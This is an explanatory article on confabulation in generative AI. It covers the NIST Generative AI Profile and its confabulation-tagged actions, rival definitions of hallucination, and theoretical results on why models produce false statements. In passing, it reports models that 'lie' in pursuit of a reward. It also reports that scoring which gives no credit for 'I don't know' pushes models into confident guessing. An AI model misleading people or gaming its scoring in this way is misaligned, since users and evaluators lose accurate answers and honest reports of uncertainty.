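# Measuring and disclosing confabulation in generative AI outputs

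## Background: how generative models produce false statements, and the NIST profile

Generative AI systems, which produce text, images or sound on request, sometimes state false things with confidence. A chatbot may cite a nonexistent court case in the same fluent prose it uses for a real one. Most people call this hallucination. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls it confabulation in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), a voluntary guide to the risks of generative AI. NIST uses the term for false or erroneous content that a system presents confidently, and for a few related faults, such as output that contradicts what the system wrote earlier.

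False outputs can cause harm when people act on them. NIST gives the example of a hospital, where a false summary of a patient's records could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis or treatment. Generative models can also invent reasoning or citations that seem to support an answer, so even a careful reader who relies on them may be misled.

### How a language model arrives at a sentence

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next one.

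Suppose a model is completing the text "The capital of Australia is". It might give Canberra a probability of 96% and Sydney 3%, because its training text repeats the fact many thousands of times. Now suppose someone asks what year a small country bridge opened, and the training text mentioned the bridge once or never. The model still has to assign probabilities to possible next words, and a year fits after "opened in". It might give 1931 a 6% chance, 1928 a 5% chance, and so on down a long list. Whichever year the software draws, the sentence will be specific and well formed. Most systems have a temperature setting, and lowering it favors the most likely tokens. A low temperature gets rid of the occasional wrong answer of Sydney, but it does little for the bridge question, because even the most likely year is a guess.

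NIST similarly treats confabulation as a natural result of how developers design these models, since predicting the next word can produce accurate text but also text that is wrong or inconsistent. It expects more trouble with open-ended requests for long answers, and in fields that demand expertise or a lot of context. Developers now train models well beyond next-word prediction, to follow instructions and to work through a problem at length before answering, but the models still generate their answers one token at a time.

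In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program looks for passages that match the user's question, on the web or in a private collection, and the software adds them to the model's input before the model writes its answer. If a user asks when a bridge opened and a retrieved local history page gives the year, the model is most likely to repeat that year.

Search also introduces new sources of error. It may return a page about a different bridge or one that is out of date, and the model may misreport an accurate passage. Researchers therefore distinguish faithfulness, an answer's agreement with the documents the system received, from factuality, its agreement with the world. For example, an answer that accurately repeats an error from a web page is faithful but not factual.

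### Abstention and calibration

A system can also abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying that it does not know. The usefulness of abstention depends on whether the system's confidence helps predict if its answer is right. Calibration is the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right.

Suppose a model answers 200 questions and attaches a confidence to each answer. On 100 of them it reports 90% confidence and gets 72 right, so it is overconfident by 18 percentage points. On the other 100 it reports 60% confidence and gets 58 right, which is close to well calibrated. The average gap across the two groups is 10 percentage points. Researchers call this average the expected calibration error.

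If the operator now requires the model to abstain whenever its confidence is below 75%, wrong answers fall from 70 to 28, but right answers also fall, from 130 to 72. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which is greater for a drug dose than for a pub quiz. The rule works only because the 90% group was more accurate than the 60% group. If both groups had been equally accurate, the rule would have removed right and wrong answers in equal proportion.

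After the rule is applied, the model in the example is wrong on 14% of all the questions and on 28% of the questions it answered. Either figure could be called the "hallucination rate", so published rates may not be comparable.

### Where the NIST profile came from

In January 2023 NIST released the AI Risk Management Framework 1.0, a general and voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. That October President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which directed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, to develop a generative AI companion to the framework. NIST released the companion on 26 July 2024 as NIST AI 600-1, subtitled *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*. NIST uses "profile" to mean the framework as applied to one technology or setting. Autio, Schwartz and six colleagues wrote it with contributions from a public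 working group.

Like its parent, the profile is voluntary. It imposes no duty on anyone and sets no penalty.

The NIST profile lists twelve risks, and a footnote offers one way to group them. The first group, malfunctions of the model itself, includes confabulation; dangerous, violent or hateful content; harmful bias or homogenization (outputs that grow too much alike); and value chain and component integration (suppliers' parts that nobody can trace or vet). The second group, misuse by people, includes information or capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons; obscene, degrading or abusive content; information security; information integrity (the spread of misleading content); and human-AI configuration (which includes excessive trust in a system). The third group, risks to society at large, includes environmental impacts and intellectual property. Data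 privacy belongs to all three groups.

The sorting is loose, as NIST admits. Misinformation can begin as an innocent confabulation, and excessive trust makes any confabulation more dangerous.

NIST's suggested actions for these risks reflect the interests of the working group, which limited itself to four considerations. Governance means the policies, oversight and supplier contracts through which an organisation controls its AI systems. Content provenance is a record of where content came from and how it changed. Pre-deployment testing covers what developers and buyers measure before release, and incident disclosure means recording and reporting harm afterwards. All four might apply to confabulation, but the working group did not organise its work around it.

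### The actions that carry the confabulation tag

Most of the profile consists of tables listing 212 suggested actions. The tables follow the framework's four functions: Govern (GV), Map (MP, which means establishing context and identifying risks), Measure (MS) and Manage (MG). Each action has an identifier and tags for one or more of the twelve risks. Eighteen actions have the tag "Confabulation".

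| Action | What NIST suggests, in brief | Other risks tagged |
|---|---|---|
| GV-1.3-002 | Set minimum performance thresholds for approving deployment | CBRN; dangerous content |
| GV-4.1-001 | Keep improving risk measurement; use documentation and explanation techniques | None |
| GV-5.1-002 | Inform users about interactions with the system beforehand, above all where risks are greater | Human-AI configuration |
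| MS-2.3-001 | Consider a model's baseline benchmark results before fine-tuning it or adding retrieval | Information security |
| MS-2.3-002 | Check claims about capabilities with empirically validated methods | Information security |
| MS-2.3-004 | Test in a purpose-built environment, such as NIST's Dioptra | Six others |
| MS-2.5-001 | Do not extrapolate from narrow, unsystematic or anecdotal tests | Human-AI configuration |
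| MS-2.5-003 | Verify sources and citations in outputs, before release and afterwards | None |
| MS-2.6-005 | Verify that the system can monitor outputs and recover from errors when security problems arise | Information integrity; information security |
| MS-2.9-001 | Apply explanation methods and document the results | None |
| MS-2.13-001 | Estimate each metric's error and show that it captures the intended concept | Information integrity; harmful bias |
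| MS-3.2-001 | Set up ways to identify emerging risks, with outside advice | Human-AI configuration |
| MS-4.2-002 | Evaluate the system in real-world scenarios | Human-AI configuration; information security |
| MG-2.2-009 | Consider responsible uses of synthetic data and privacy techniques | Data privacy; intellectual property; information integrity; harmful bias |
| MG-3.2-009 | Retrain or retire pre-trained models that perform outside set limits | CBRN |
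| MG-4.1-002 | Monitor systems after deployment and check that the monitoring works | CBRN; information security |
| MG-4.1-004 | Use active learning to find failures and unexpected outputs | None |
| MG-4.3-002 | Record and track reported errors, near-misses and negative impacts | Information integrity |

Most of this is sound advice for almost any software. The explanation methods in GV-4.1-001 and MS-2.9-001 are ways to find out which parts of an input influenced an output, for instance by deleting a word and seeing whether the answer changes. They may help an engineer trace an error, but they do not count errors. Action MS-2.5-003, on sources and citations, comes closest to checking a false statement directly. It concerns attribution, the link between a single claim and a source that supports it.

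No action in the Map tables has the "Confabulation" tag, even though two of them address false output more directly than most of the eighteen actions that do have it. In MP-2.3-001 NIST suggests comparing outputs with known ground truth, and in MP-2.3-003 it suggests fact-checking what the system generates. Both are tagged only "Information Integrity", so an organisation that filtered the tables for "Confabulation" would miss them.

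No action on content provenance carries the confabulation tag either. NIST tags every action that mentions provenance with "Information Integrity", sometimes alongside other tags. Incident handling has a slightly stronger connection to confabulation through MG-4.3-002, which involves a log of errors and near-misses, but NIST tags most other incident actions for information security or human-AI configuration.

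The tables give little guidance on measuring confabulation. NIST names specific tests for harmful bias, including Winogender Schemas, a set of paired sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. It names no benchmark, error rate or threshold for confabulation, and GV-1.3-002 leaves each organisation to choose its own. None of the 212 actions covers calibration in the sense of matching confidence to accuracy. The closest to abstention is GV-3.2-003, on deciding which kinds of query a system should refuse, but it concerns acceptable use more than the limits of what a model can answer correctly.

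In 2024, NIST warned that existing pre-deployment tests might be inadequate or poorly matched to the setting in which people would use a system, and that a good score on a professional licensing exam does not guarantee validity or reliability in that profession. MS-2.5-001 and MS-4.2-002 give advice that addresses this warning. They are probably the most useful of the eighteen suggested actions for a reader of benchmark results, because they apply to any benchmark.

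### What has become of the profile

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had directed NIST to write the profile, on 20 January 2025. The revocation did not withdraw the profile, because NIST had already written it and no legal duty in it depended on the order staying in force. In June 2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still listed the July 2024 edition and no later one.

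The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025 directed NIST to revise the framework that the profile is based on and remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, but not to confabulation. NIST uses the term "misinformation" in the profile to explain information integrity, the tag on every provenance action. In April 2026 NIST issued a concept note for a separate profile on AI in critical infrastructure, and by June it had announced that it was revising version 1.0 of the framework.

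On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of the successor for public comment, called the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. "SI" stands for "super intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November that an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use that term for AI without changing the legal definition. By the day after the order, NIST had retitled its AI topic page *Super intelligence*. The new name therefore does not mean that NIST has shifted its focus from ordinary chatbots to more powerful systems.

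The draft replaces the parent framework, and the emblem on its announcement still shows Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. But the profile's identifiers refer to the subcategories of version 1.0. For example, GV-1.3-002 is the second action under Govern 1.3. If the final text renumbers or rewrites those subcategories, NIST will have to update the profile or leave it referring to a superseded document.

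Work on one of the four considerations has progressed separately. In May 2026 NIST brought together more than 400 people from government, industry and universities to discuss how organisations handle AI incidents, including both cyberattacks on AI systems and harms from malfunction. It published their views in November as *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). NIST lists evidence collection, the sharing of incident information and a clearer division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users as areas for future work.

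## Competing definitions of confabulation and hallucination

People who count confabulations use different definitions of the word. NIST defines it so broadly that it covers nearly everything people call hallucination. Other researchers use it for one narrow type of error, but they disagree about which type. The question "What is the capital of Australia?" illustrates most of these differences. The right answer is Canberra, and the common wrong answer is Sydney.

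### The parts of NIST's definition

The core of NIST's definition is confidently stated falsehood. A chatbot that wrongly answers "Sydney" without hedging has confabulated. The answer "I'm not sure, but it may be Sydney" is also wrong, but it seems to fall outside that core because it isn't stated confidently. NIST gives no test for confidence, so an evaluator has to decide whether hedged wording is enough to show a lack of it.

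NIST also counts output as confabulation when it diverges from the prompt or other input. If a user asks a model to summarize an article that wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital, and the model writes "Canberra", the summary is true but departs from the article, so it is a confabulation under this part of the definition. NIST counts self-contradiction too, such as an answer that names Canberra in its first paragraph and Sydney in its third. A reader can spot the contradiction without knowing which city is right. NIST does not mention falsehood or confidence for either divergence or self-contradiction, so including them widens the definition considerably.

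NIST discusses invented reasoning and citations separately from its definition of confabulation. They can accompany a right answer. For example, a chatbot asked for the capital of Australia might say "Canberra" and cite a statute that does not exist. An evaluator who marked only the final answer would score the response as correct.

NIST adds in a footnote that false content is mostly a problem in text. People who ask for an image, a recording or a video may want something that never happened.

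### The dispute over the word

NIST comes closest to explaining its choice of word in another footnote, where it reports that some commenters objected to "hallucination" and "fabrication" because they attribute human characteristics to a machine, which NIST lists as a risk. But "confabulation" also describes something people do, and NIST does not explain why the objection would not apply to it.

The case for "confabulation" comes mainly from medicine. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) point out in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* that a hallucination is a sensory experience with no external stimulus, and that a language model has no sensory experiences. In confabulation, a patient produces wrong details without recognising that they are wrong, as happens in dementia and in Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder. Smith et al. think this is closer to what a model does when it makes something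 up, and that the word does not imply consciousness. They concede that fewer people know the word. They also compare language models to a left brain hemisphere working without the right one, and human overseers to the missing right hemisphere. That comparison is much more speculative, and the argument about terminology does not need it.

De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, reached the same view of chatbots but kept "hallucination" for speech recognition. Systems such as OpenAI's Whisper sometimes transcribe words that nobody spoke, especially over silence or background noise, and this looks more like a false perception. De Boer and colleagues argue that the psychiatric parallel holds only for observable behavior, because language models have no episodic memory and no executive control that could break down. Unlike NIST, they consider a model that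 repeats an error from its training data to be misinformed, not confabulating. This exception is hard to apply, since nobody can tell from the answer "Sydney" whether the error came from the training data.

The argument continues in medical journals. In *Borrowing Carefully*, a letter to NEJM AI, Vannacci (2026) prefers "confabulation" and divides it into ordinary and delusional forms.

The philosophers Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reject both words. On the theory they use, a metaphor maps something familiar onto something less familiar. It can fail because the two are not similar enough, because nobody can say which parts correspond, or because the supposedly familiar thing is unclear. They conclude that no popular mental metaphor for chatbot mistakes improves understanding, and they ask what people would lose by dropping them all. They also argue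 that a system designed to be right most of the time is bound to make factual mistakes. This is a problem for the clinical analogy, because a patient confabulates when memory malfunctions, whereas a model can produce a false answer while working as designed.

The third metaphor they reject is "bullshit", in the philosophical sense of speech that is indifferent to the truth. Hicks, Humphries and Slater defend the term in *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, an essay for Scientific American. In their view, ChatGPT produces convincing text and never tries to represent the world, so it is bullshitting even when what it writes is true. The term may have merits in an argument about blame, but it is no use for measurement because right and wrong answers would both count as bullshit.

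Researchers do not agree on a preferred term either. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 study by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues in which about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication", one of the two words that NIST's commenters objected to. For measurement, though, the choice of word matters less than which outputs to count.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic, faithful and factual

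Researchers first used "hallucination" for language systems that worked from a source, such as programs that summarised articles. In a survey, Ji and colleagues separated intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which add something that cannot be verified from the source. Kim and colleagues treat this survey as the foundation of later schemes.

Suppose an article says that Australia's parliament moved to Canberra in 1927. A summary that gives the year as 1937 contains an intrinsic error. A summary that says parliament moved "from Melbourne" in 1927, when the article never mentions Melbourne, contains an extrinsic one. The Melbourne detail happens to be true. Extrinsic content may be true or false, and Cao and colleagues called a 2022 paper on the subject *Hallucinated but Factual!*

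This scheme does not work well for a chatbot that answers from memory, because there is no source to contradict. Later surveys therefore separated failures of factuality from failures of faithfulness. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) adds a category for logical fallacies. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, a survey by Zhang and colleagues, distinguishes conflicts with the input, with the context and with the facts, which correspond closely to NIST's divergence, self-contradiction and falsehood.

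The older terms have since changed meaning. *FFE-Hallu* (2026), a benchmark of Persian idioms and proverbs, describes extrinsic hallucinations as information unsupported by known facts. By that description, the true detail about Melbourne would no longer count as an extrinsic hallucination. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a broad survey, uses "intrinsic" for causes in the model and "extrinsic" for causes in its knowledge. Two papers can therefore both report extrinsic hallucination rates while measuring almost unrelated things.

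Researchers also differ over what to compare an output with. The main errors in *FFE-Hallu* are invented proverbs, which a fact-checker cannot look up in an encyclopedia, so somebody who knows Persian has to recognise that speakers do not say them. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares outputs with the training data. That suits its subject, a training technique that limits how much a model can learn from any one record, but a correct fact counts as a "finetuning hallucination" if the model learned it in its original training and the later, specialised training data did not contain it. Read literally, the definition would also not count "Sydney" as a hallucination if enough web pages in the training data contained the same mistake.

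Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to bring these uses together. They define hallucination as inaccurate internal modelling of a world, in a form the user can observe. The "world" may be a knowledge base, a source document or anything else, so long as the evaluator specifies which. This sensible requirement would prevent much of the confusion over intrinsic and extrinsic errors. The definition does not settle whether a hedged wrong answer counts, or whether an error that disappears when the user asks again is the same fault as one that persists.

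### Sorting errors by rewording the question

In an October 2026 paper, Kim and colleagues, a large group led from the University of Oxford, count only confident errors as hallucinations. They define a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. They chose this definition partly for practical reasons. Almost everything a current model writes is fluent and plausible, so plausibility no longer distinguishes hallucinations from other output, and confident errors are more dangerous because they give the reader no cue to check. They also asked models to attach a percentage to each answer. The models usually gave high scores to their wrong answers and scores near zero when they declined to answer, so the percentages added little information beyond the wording.

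They then divide hallucinations by whether rewording the question can get the right answer. If it can, the model evidently had access to the knowledge and failed to apply it, and they call the error a semantic illusion. If it can't, the knowledge is probably missing or out of reach, and they call the error a confabulation.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. De Boer and colleagues use this standard example of a semantic illusion to illustrate confabulation.

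To apply the test, an evaluator takes a question Q with a known answer, the original prompt c₀, and a set V(Q) of other conditions. The conditions combine paraphrases that add no hints, different instructions, and different sampling settings. Each response is either correct, an expression of uncertainty, or a committed wrong answer. The question then gets one label for the model under test:

| Label | Response to the original prompt | Responses across c₀ and V(Q) |
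|---|---|---|
| No hallucination | Correct | Any |
| Semantic illusion | Not correct | At least one correct |
| Expressed uncertainty | Not correct | None correct, at least one uncertain |
| Confabulation | Not correct | None correct, none uncertain |

These labels do not always match the verbal definition. If a model answers "I don't know" to the original question and "Canberra" to a paraphrase, it has stated nothing false, but the question still counts as a semantic illusion, and therefore a hallucination, under the formal rule.

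A mismatch in the other direction affects many more questions. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, two small models with downloadable weights, on trivia and other short factual questions. With three instructions that asked only for a brief answer, 36% of the questions the models got wrong were confabulations, 62% were semantic illusions and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When the researchers added a fourth instruction, which told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%, although the models' answers to the original prompts had not changed. A single admission of uncertainty under any of the instructions moves a question out of the hallucination category, even if an ordinary user would have received a confident falsehood. A published confabulation rate that uses this definition therefore means little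 without the instructions used to measure it.

### Why ten paraphrases, and what the rate bounds

However many paraphrases of a question are tested, one more might succeed where the others failed. Kim and colleagues therefore wrote 30 paraphrases per question with the help of AI and checked how quickly the labels settled as they used more of them. At about ten, agreement with the labels from the full set reached a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.8, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. The share of confabulations that turned into semantic illusions also levelled off, at around a fifth. Llama produced identical text across sampling settings only 34% of the time, but its labels agreed 85% of the time. The researchers recommend using about ten paraphrases with little or no randomness in sampling, and including a plot to show that the labels have settled on the data in question.

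Testing more paraphrases can reclassify a confabulation as a semantic illusion if a new wording produces the right answer, but it can never do the reverse, because the earlier correct answer still counts. The measured confabulation rate can therefore only fall as testers try more wordings, and the researchers treat it as an upper bound on how much knowledge prompting cannot reach.

That is right for the first set of instructions, where almost no responses expressed uncertainty. With the fourth instruction, the 4% no longer bounds unreachable knowledge, because the models also never correctly answered the 32% of questions in the uncertain group. The figure to use would be 36%.

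A lucky guess can also pass for knowledge. If a model guessing the year a small bridge opened gives the right year a probability of 6%, it has a 46% chance of hitting that year at least once in ten independent attempts, and the question would then count as a semantic illusion. Low randomness reduces this problem, but a paraphrase can still change the model's guess. The researchers checked that their paraphrases gave away almost no information about the answers, which rules out hints but not luck. On a typical semantic illusion, the models were right on only about four or five of the 30 paraphrases. Some of those successes must reflect real knowledge, particularly where the answer is an unusual name that nobody would guess. When the answer is a year or comes from some other short list of candidates, the label is weaker evidence that the model knows it.

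### What researchers have been counting

Kim and colleagues also examined 91 papers on text models, all with "hallucination" in the title and published at five leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 32 (35%) defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Another 36 defined it as any factual error, whether or not the model expressed doubt. Nineteen defined it as output unfaithful to a source, and four as output inconsistent with itself.

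Fifty of the 91 papers did not check whether an error survived rewording. The appendix classes 48 of the 91 as studying errors that require new knowledge, at least in part, to fix. Of those 48, 41 had not tested different wordings, though some are benchmarks that were not meant to fix anything. The researchers are concerned that people may be adding retrieval or retraining to fix errors that a different prompt would have fixed. Selecting papers by title leaves out work that uses terms such as "factuality", so the proportions describe papers that use the term "hallucination" and may not hold for research on false output in general.

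They then surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers before telling them about the new taxonomy. Twenty-three said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work. Nineteen said one of the most important dimensions for classifying hallucinations was the availability of knowledge, meaning whether the model lacks a fact or misapplies one it has. The sample is small and the respondents volunteered, so the exact proportions deserve little weight, but the gap between 23 and four is unlikely to be due to chance.

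### Wrong and arbitrary

An earlier Oxford paper, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, Nature, 2024), gives "confabulation" almost the opposite meaning. It applies the word to claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary". An answer is arbitrary if it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that sets the software's random draws. In the paper's example, a model given identical instructions is asked about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug, and sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D.

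The research group OATML excludes from its definition of confabulation errors that a model makes consistently because its training data contained a misconception, systematic failures of reasoning, and cases in which a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward. The group argues that these errors have different causes and that a single category for all of them is unhelpful. The definition also suits the group's detection method, semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of an answer varies when the model answers repeatedly. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a plain account of the work, describes the key test as asking again with a different seed and getting a different answer.

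Yarin Gal co-wrote both the 2024 and the 2026 papers, but the later one does not cite the earlier. The two groups agree on which errors are worse. In a statement from the University of Oxford (2024), Farquhar said that the most dangerous failures come from a system that is "confident and systematic" in doing something bad, and that the new method would not catch consistent mistakes. Kim and colleagues now use "confabulations" for roughly these persistent, confident errors.

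Both senses are still used, and some authors blend them. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes confabulation as answering without sufficient knowledge, which leads to arbitrary or mutually inconsistent answers. Insufficient knowledge and inconsistency often occur together, but a model can lack a fact and give the same wrong answer every time, and the sotorasib model evidently had some access to the right answer.

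*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) defines confabulation by the content of a single answer. Software converts the answer into a point in a mathematical space where texts with similar vocabulary and subject lie close together. Marín calls the answer a confabulation if its point lies outside the region of plausible answers, as it might for an invented institution or mechanism. If a model names Sydney as Australia's capital, the answer lies inside that region, near "Canberra", so Marín classes it as a factual error rather than a confabulation.

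### One question under each definition

Suppose someone puts the question about Australia's capital to a model several times in its original wording, and then in ten other wordings.

| What the model answers | NIST | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" at first, "Canberra" on some repeats | Confabulation whenever it says Sydney | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
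| "Sydney" every time, in every wording | Confabulation | Consistent error, not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| "Sydney", "Melbourne" or "Perth", never "Canberra" | Confabulation | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| "Sydney" on every repeat, "Canberra" in some other wordings | Confabulation whenever it says Sydney | Not a confabulation, if the test only repeats one prompt | Semantic illusion |
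| "Perhaps Sydney, but I'm not sure" every time | Outside the core definition | Not arbitrary, so not a confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
| "Sydney" on every repeat, "I don't know" in one other wording, never "Canberra" | Confabulation whenever it says Sydney | Not a confabulation, if the test only repeats one prompt | Expressed uncertainty |

The Oxford definitions give opposite results in the first two rows. The result in the first row also depends on the order of the responses. If the model's initial response had been "Canberra", the 2026 rule would classify the question as no hallucination, no matter how many later responses were "Sydney".

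The choice of definition can greatly change a published rate. Suppose a model gives a confident wrong first answer to 100 questions. When asked again, it gives a mix of right and wrong answers on 60 of them, repeats the same wrong answer on 25 however the question is worded, and gives various wrong answers but never the right one on 15. NIST's definition yields 100 confabulations, Farquhar's 75 and Kim's 40. The last two counts have only 15 questions in common. A developer could reduce the 75 by having the model answer several times and withholding answers that vary, but this would not catch the wrong answers that the model repeats on the other 25 questions.

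## Theory: why models confabulate and why scoring encourages it

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), give one explanation of confabulation for each stage of a model's training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They prove that a good imitation will contain some false statements even if every sentence in the text is true. Developers then refine the model, and tests that give no credit for "I don't know" encourage it to guess. The paper uses "hallucination" for any plausible falsehood, whether the model repeats an error or varies it. A version has since appeared in Nature.

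### Telling valid statements from errors

The proof starts with the task of deciding whether a statement is valid, which seems easier than writing one. Kalai and colleagues call this the Is-It-Valid problem. They divide a finite set of plausible statements into valid ones, V, which include "I don't know", and errors, E. Half of the test items come from the training text, which they assume contains no errors, and the other half are random draws from E.

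Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, the statement counts as accepted. Otherwise it counts as rejected. The model's results on the test then limit how accurate its own writing can be:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- **err** is the probability that a statement the model generates is an error.
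- **err_iiv** is the share of the Is-It-Valid test that the model gets wrong.
- **|V|/|E|** is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is usually small, because there are more ways to be wrong than right.
- **δ** is the gap between how often the model generates statements above the 1/|E| threshold and how often the training text contains them.

The proof treats the two kinds of mistake separately. If the model accepts some errors, it gives each one a probability above 1/|E|, so it generates them at least as often as their share of E. If it rejects some valid statements, part of the training text lies below the threshold, and the model must generate statements below the threshold about equally often, to within δ. Valid statements below the threshold make up at most |V|/|E| of all output, since there are at most |V| of them, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|.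 The rest of the output below the threshold must be errors. The bound has a factor of two because each kind of mistake comes from only one half of the test.

### Birthdays and facts that appear once

Suppose 20% of the birthday questions put to a model are about people whose birthdays aren't in its training text. Each question has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". The model answers the other 80% of questions correctly and guesses uniformly among the 365 dates for the unknown birthdays. Each of those dates has a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects all of them, including the right one. The right dates it rejects make up 20% of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 10%. With δ at zero, the bound is 20% minus 2/364, or about 19.5%. The model's actual error rate is 19.9%, because one in 365 of its guesses is right.

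A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the birthdays a text mentions only once to estimate the share it leaves out. If 200 out of 1,000 birthday mentions are of people whose birthday comes up only once, the next mention has roughly a 20% chance of being of somebody new. Kalai and colleagues call the share of these one-time mentions the singleton rate. If it is 20%, they expect a model to be wrong on at least 20% of birthday questions right after pretraining.

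The model may have memorised the singletons, so they are not necessarily the birthdays it gets wrong. They are used only to estimate how many other birthdays are missing from the training text. The rate is also a share of mentions, not of people, and the prediction assumes that users ask about each person roughly as often as the training text mentions them, so users who ask mostly about celebrities will see fewer errors.

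The "at least 20%" figure is also rounded. The full theorem, which holds with 99% probability, subtracts δ, the 2/364 and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples, the last term is about 12 percentage points, so the bound is below 8%. With a billion, the term is half a point. The bound is close to the best possible for large N, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a learning method whose error rate is barely above the singleton rate.

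The theorem generalises a result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023). That result covered only arbitrary facts, such as who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday, and left out users' questions and the option of answering "I don't know". Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to be wrong about arithmetic or about facts that the training text repeats. Titles of published articles usually appear in many places, so invented references need another explanation, such as a model too small to store all the titles.

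The newer bound also covers errors that come from a poor model. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3. The missing-fact argument does not explain this error, since the question contains all the information needed to answer it. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, spelled the word out and counted one D.

Miao and Kearns, in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), tested the singleton argument in controlled simulations and found that the hallucination rate rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared once. They also deliberately made the model less calibrated by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, which in some cases halved the hallucination rate. Both results match the theory's predictions, although a simulation with a few thousand examples differs greatly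 from a commercial chatbot.

### Whether the bound survives further training

The bound guarantees errors only when δ is small. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because whenever δ is not zero, the model could fit the text better by rescaling the probabilities above the threshold. Later training optimizes for other objectives, and nothing in it keeps δ small.

Suppose developers teach the birthday model to say "I don't know" about the 20% of people it has no information on, so that it makes no errors. All its output now lies above the threshold, compared with 80% of the training text, so δ is 20 percentage points and the bound drops below zero. This model is very well calibrated in the ordinary sense, and counts as "miscalibrated" here only because it no longer imitates its training text.

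Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which are models with no training after pretraining. They point out that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by combining a database of questions and answers with a calculator and having it respond "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that accuracy will still never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer.

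A large δ lets a model avoid errors but does not ensure that it will. OpenAI's 2023 tests of GPT-4 showed good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration afterwards. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the work, Vempala blames later training that penalizes "I don't know" as harshly as an error. He says this destroys calibration and produces confident guesses.

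### The argument that no model can avoid hallucination

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reach a much more sweeping conclusion by a different route. Their argument has four premises:

1. A trained language model is a computable function, which returns an output for every possible input string.
2. The truth is a function f that assigns exactly one correct output to every input.
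3. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it disagrees with f on at least one input.
4. f may be any computable function.

The proof then uses Cantor's diagonal argument. For any collection of models that a computer program could list, it puts every training stage of every model into one list and all possible inputs into another. It defines f so that its value on the first input differs from the first model's output, its value on the second input differs from the second model's output, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong at least once. To make each model wrong infinitely often, the proof instead defines f so that its value on each input differs from the outputs of the model at the same position in the list and all earlier models. The training stages of a single model also form a list, so the result covers any model.

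The mathematics is sound, but the fourth premise lets the prover choose the truth after seeing the models. The theorem shows that each model gets some possible f wrong, but not that this f has anything to do with birthdays, court cases or drug doses. Xu and colleagues reason that their formal world is part of the real one, so real models must hallucinate too. That follows only if people expect the model to solve every computable problem. They do give some real tasks that are too hard for current models, such as listing every string of length n in a two-letter alphabet, which takes exponential time.

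Abstention does not fit well into this framework. Each input has only one correct output, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless that is f's output. But Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also accept that their theorem for individual models does not apply to models with retrieval or other tools, because the tools supply information about f that was not in the training examples.

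The theorem is also compatible with a very low error rate, because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. If people choose whole numbers so that 0 comes up half the time, 1 a quarter of the time, 2 an eighth and so on, they will pick a number above 20 less than once in a million tries, even though there are infinitely many such numbers. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) make this point and prove that, with enough correct training data, the probability of a hallucination can be arbitrarily close to zero, whatever the correct answers are.

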